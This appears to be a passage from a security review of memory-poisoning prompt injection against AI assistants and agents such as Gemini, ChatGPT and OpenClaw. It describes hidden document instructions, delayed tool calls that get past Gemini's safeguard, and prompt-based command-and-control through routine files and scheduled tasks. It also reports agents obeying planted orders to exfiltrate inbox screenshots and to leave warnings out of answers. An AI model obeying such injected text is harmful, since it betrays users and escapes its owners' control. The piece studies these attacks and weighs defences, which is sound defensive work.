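Google's Gemini can also save facts about its users, and in February 2025 Rehberger showed that a document could add to this memory. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* reports that Gemini generally would not call sensitive tools, including the memory tool, while processing untrusted content. Rehberger had looked for this protection in ChatGPT and not found it.

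Rehberger got around this by delaying the call. He uploaded a document about Albert Einstein and asked Gemini for a summary. Hidden text in the document made Gemini end the summary with an instruction to save certain details about the user if he replied with a word such as "yes". Gemini then asked whether he would like to learn more about Einstein. When he said yes, Gemini treated the save as something he had requested and recorded that he was 102 years old and thought the Earth was flat.

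The condition was visible in the summary, and Gemini showed a notice when it saved the memory, so an attentive user had two chances to spot the attack. The attack also required the user to keep chatting after the summary. Google rated the likelihood and impact as low. Rehberger replied that the impact on an individual user could still be significant, since a false memory may influence many later answers. He gave no success rate and did not try to make Gemini fetch orders, so the test shows only that a stranger could plant memories in a second major assistant.

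### Agent Commander

A hijacked ChatGPT account could check for instructions only when its user opened a chat. Rehberger attacked three agents that can work unattended (OpenClaw, Kimi Claw and NanoClaw) for Agent Commander, the control server he presented in March 2026. According to Embrace The Red, he reached OpenClaw with an email, which the agent read without being asked. Kimi Claw connected to the server after analysing a document, and NanoClaw after visiting a website.

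OpenClaw regularly rereads a file of routine jobs, so Rehberger's injection added an instruction there to contact his server. NanoClaw has no such file, so the injection created a scheduled task instead. Like the planted memory in ZombAI, both methods made the agent check repeatedly for new commands.

The orders could be broad requests in ordinary language. Rehberger told one OpenClaw agent to open an Outlook inbox, take a screenshot and upload it to his server, and the agent worked out the steps. OpenClaw also lets an agent finish a routine check without messaging its owner, which hid the check-ins well, but in ZombAI every check-in should have produced a "Memory updated" notice.

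Rehberger's control was unreliable because the agents sometimes ignored the planted instructions, followed only part of them or noticed them. He found that Claude Opus 4.6 caught more attacks than other models, though he could still get past it after some testing. Many users run the routine checks on cheaper models to save money, and he thinks this makes detection less likely. The demonstration shows that prompt-based C2 works on several agents, but it doesn't show how long an attacker could expect to keep control of one.

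### The promptware survey

Brodt and colleagues checked 36 attacks and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 for seven stages, including the initial injection, persistence, command and control (C2) and the final harm. They found C2 run purely through prompts in only two: ZombAI and Reprompt, a January 2026 attack on Microsoft Copilot. In some other cases, such as Rehberger's attack on Claude, prompt injection installed conventional malware, which provided the remote control.

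Reprompt began with a link that opened Copilot with the attacker's text already entered. Copilot then repeatedly fetched new prompts from the attacker's server, so the attacker could change its task each time. This control lasted only for the session, which fits poorly with the survey's definition of persistence as a foothold that lasts across sessions. ZombAI is therefore the only one of the 36 cases in which an attacker could use prompts alone to send new orders to later conversations.

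According to Brodt and colleagues, C2 requires the attack to persist, because otherwise nothing makes the assistant return for more orders. The assistant must also be able to fetch outside content, or it can only repeat what the attacker planted at the start.

The survey also distinguishes two kinds of persistence. A planted email or document in a collection that the assistant searches takes effect only when a search retrieves it, while a planted memory in ChatGPT loads into every conversation. In the survey's main table, 17 of the 36 cases have some form of persistence. Nine depend on retrieval, and six load every time, including three attacks on ChatGPT: SpAIware, ZombAI and Radware's ZombieAgent. The remaining two of the 17 are Reprompt and a worm that persisted in code repositories.

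An experiment in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) suggests that this difference matters. Hermes, an agent that loads its saved memory at the start of each session, was more vulnerable in every class of attack tested than OpenClaw, which reads its memory only when it calls a search tool. But Hermes also had looser rules about what to save, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of automatic loading.

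The survey's tables show attacks becoming more elaborate. None of the three cases from 2023 had four or more stages, but seven of the 12 from 2024 did, as did 15 of the 21 from 2025 to January 2026. (The abstract and introduction give lower totals.) But Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, and most were demonstrations by researchers, so the trend partly reflects what researchers decided to try and what newer assistants could do. The two cases of prompt-based C2 among the 36 don't show how common it is in real attacks, and the survey ended before Agent Commander.

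### Success rates in the laboratory

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to a consumer assistant. They hid instructions in news articles, legal filings, code and other documents, and gave these to six models that could save memories. The attacker controlled only the document and could not see the user's memories or take part in later chats. To find effective wording, they had one model propose injections and another criticise the failures, until they had a template that worked with many documents and false memories.

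The researchers used 700 pairs, each consisting of a document and a false memory. In 500 pairs the false memory concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or similar matters, and in 200 it concerned actions, such as where to upload files. They tested separately whether a model saved a false memory and whether it later used it. The table gives results for models that decided for themselves what to save, as ChatGPT did in 2024. The last column covers only cases where the false memory was already in the model's input and the new task was related to that memory.

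| Model | False preference or belief saved | False memory about actions saved | Action memory affected a related task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |

The wording of the injection greatly affected how often the attack worked. An older attack, which disguised the injection as a user review, planted false preferences in GPT-5.5 only 4.2% of the time. The software around the model also mattered, since GPT-5.5 became harder to attack when the researchers presented documents and memory tools in the style of Claude or Gemini.

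Pulipaka and colleagues then estimated how often the whole attack succeeded, from the document to the later effect, with a separate program choosing which memories to load. When the later request was related to the false memory, the attack succeeded 41% to 74% of the time for preferences and beliefs, depending on the model, and 3% to 66% for actions. For unrelated requests, it succeeded at most 5% of the time.

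That last result is weak evidence against ZombAI, which had to work even if the user typed only "hello". ChatGPT loaded all its saved notes without searching for relevant ones, and Rehberger's note explicitly told it to act at the start of each conversation. A false preference for a brand of drink, by contrast, gives a model no reason to act in a chat about tax. The experiment also used fixed goals, so its figures don't cover ZombAI's repeated fetching of orders.

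The researchers also tried attacks by hand on the live websites. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4, saved the intended memory in 24 of 25 cases, as did Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers picked attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so these are not typical success rates. The selection clearly mattered for Claude, which rarely saved memories about actions in the main test. The live tests do show that at least the memory-saving step of the attack worked on real products in 2026.

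*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) studies a simulated office assistant that handles email and calendar invitations. In one example of the paper's attack, called GhostWriter, the attacker sends an email saying that a colleague's address has changed. The assistant saves the new address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, it sends the message to the attacker.

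The study tested 16 such scenarios on five memory systems, each with four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini. On average, the assistants saved the false information about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60% of the time. The 98% figure is less striking because most of these systems store nearly everything they receive, whereas ChatGPT in 2024 stored information selectively. The 60% figure is more informative about the effects of a false memory once it is saved, although the test used invented emails and a memory covering only one working week.

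A longer conversation history can weaken the attack. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) inserted one injection into a sequence of tasks and measured how many later tasks it affected, using GPT-5.6 Luna and five memory systems. When all the tasks were similar, the systems carried out the attacker's aim in 8% to 21% of later tasks, or 9% to 46% after another model had refined the injection. With mixed tasks and about 48 ordinary conversations already in memory, the range was 0% to 5%. Mixing the tasks explains part of the drop, but every system's rate was also lower than it had been on mixed tasks without the earlier conversations.

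Even then, 45% of the sequences on one system, Memora, contained at least one successful attack. Most of the protection came from the many harmless memories, which made the system less likely to retrieve the injected text. An assistant that loads every saved note, as ChatGPT did when Rehberger attacked it, would benefit much less.

### Memory injection outside research

The best evidence of memory injection in ordinary use comes from Microsoft (2026). Its security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies that tried to influence assistants' memories. The companies were real businesses in fields such as finance, health and law, and one sold security products.

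Most of them used a "Summarize with AI" button. The button opens the user's assistant with a prefilled message that asks for a summary and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Because the instruction arrives as the user's own message, a rule that blocks memory changes after the assistant reads a web page might not stop it. Anyone can add such a button with CiteMET, a free software package that its makers market as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

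Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many people clicked the buttons, how many assistants saved the memory, or whether anyone received worse advice. It says effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that several previously reported attacks no longer worked on its own Copilot. Its stories of a ruined business and a misled parent are hypothetical. The prompts it quotes plant a fixed recommendation and do not tell the assistant to return for new instructions, so they are evidence of attempted persistence but not of C2.

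Laboratory work suggests how much harm a short planted preference can do. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, asked five models to summarise a web page containing a single line meant for AI assistants. In every trial, two of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, recorded that the user wanted very short answers without warnings. When they then answered everyday questions on topics such as health and money, they left out something critical in 84% and 93% of answers respectively, almost always without saying so. A user would find this hard to notice because every sentence in the answer could still be true.

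Criminals have also targeted the material that agents reread. Many of the attempts involve skills, add-ons that people download to give an agent new abilities. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) reports that attackers are using OpenClaw skills to change what an agent does the next time it wakes, among other things. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 public OpenClaw skills, classed 49 as likely malicious and found one that fills the agent's memory with content the attacker controls. Finding a malicious skill in a public collection doesn't show that anyone installed it or that it worked.

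Expert Insights' *TrapDoor Crypto Stealer Targets AI Developers in Coordinated Campaign* (2026) describes a campaign called TrapDoor, which the security company Socket identified in May 2026. Attackers uploaded more than 34 malicious packages to sites where programmers get code. The packages were built to steal passwords and cryptocurrency, and also planted altered versions of the instruction files that coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor read when they work on a project. The campaign is good evidence that criminals consider these files worth attacking, but much weaker evidence that the assistants followed the altered instructions.

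### Defences and their costs

Simply telling a model not to save memories from outside content works poorly. When Pulipaka and colleagues added such a warning to the system prompt, GPT-5.5 still saved false preferences and beliefs 94.6% of the time. A more carefully optimised warning reduced this to 1.2%, and Kimi K2.6's rate to 6.2%. When the attacker could adapt the injection to the new warning, the rates rose to 15.2% for GPT-5.5 and 64.6% for Kimi K2.6.

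Another defence is to have the user confirm each memory. Rehberger recommended this to both Google and OpenAI. Brodt and colleagues list it as a defence against planted memories that load every time, and judge the burden on users and developers to be moderate. It is weaker against false facts that look ordinary, because a user has little reason to refuse a memory that a colleague has a new email address. An agent working unattended would also have to stop and wait for an answer.

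Developers can also record where each memory came from. According to Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*, OpenClaw did not do this and stored web pages, user commands and the output of skills in the same way, with no trust level or expiry date. Torres and colleagues built a defence called AM-Sentry, in which a language model scores each memory before it is saved, on points such as who sent it and whether it could change the agent's behaviour. Fixed rules then accept or reject the memory. A second check screens memories when the agent retrieves them.

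With both checks at their strictest, GhostWriter's average success rate fell below 12% on three of the models and to 20% on Llama. In a closer look at one memory system, the defence usually lowered an answer-accuracy score by only 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also needs extra model calls for every memory. The attackers in the test did not know about the defence, so a determined attacker might do better.

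Records of where a memory came from can also be wrong. In the Gemini attack, the false memory came from a document, but Gemini saved it after the user said "yes". A system that looked only at the latest message would have labelled the memory as coming from the user. To label it correctly, the system would have to track the text from the document through the summary and into the memory.

Another option is to wipe the memory regularly, which limits how long an attack lasts and can remove copies that a user would miss. Yang and colleagues found that agents often wrote a planted instruction into new memories as they worked. With the refined injections, 37% to 63% of the later sessions that retrieved poisoned text, depending on the system, retrieved at least one such copy, so deleting the original memory would not have been enough. But a full reset also deletes everything useful and does not prevent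 another infection. Brodt and colleagues rate it as burdensome for both users and developers.

The remaining approach is to limit what an assistant can do after it reads untrusted content. In one version, the assistant plans its actions from the user's request before it opens any outside page, and cannot add others afterward. An injection could then no longer trigger the memory tool in a task that didn't call for it, though it could still change the details of a planned action, such as the text of an email. The assistant also becomes less able to adapt to what it reads. Gemini's simpler restriction failed because it lapsed at the user's next message. Rehberger recommended requiring the user's approval for every sensitive action once untrusted content has entered a chat.

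This would heavily restrict an agent such as OpenClaw, which may read email and web pages all day. For these agents, Rehberger suggests limiting the damage instead. He runs OpenClaw on a separate computer with its own accounts and inboxes, and he advises companies to monitor the agent's instruction files for changes and have a way to shut the agent down immediately.
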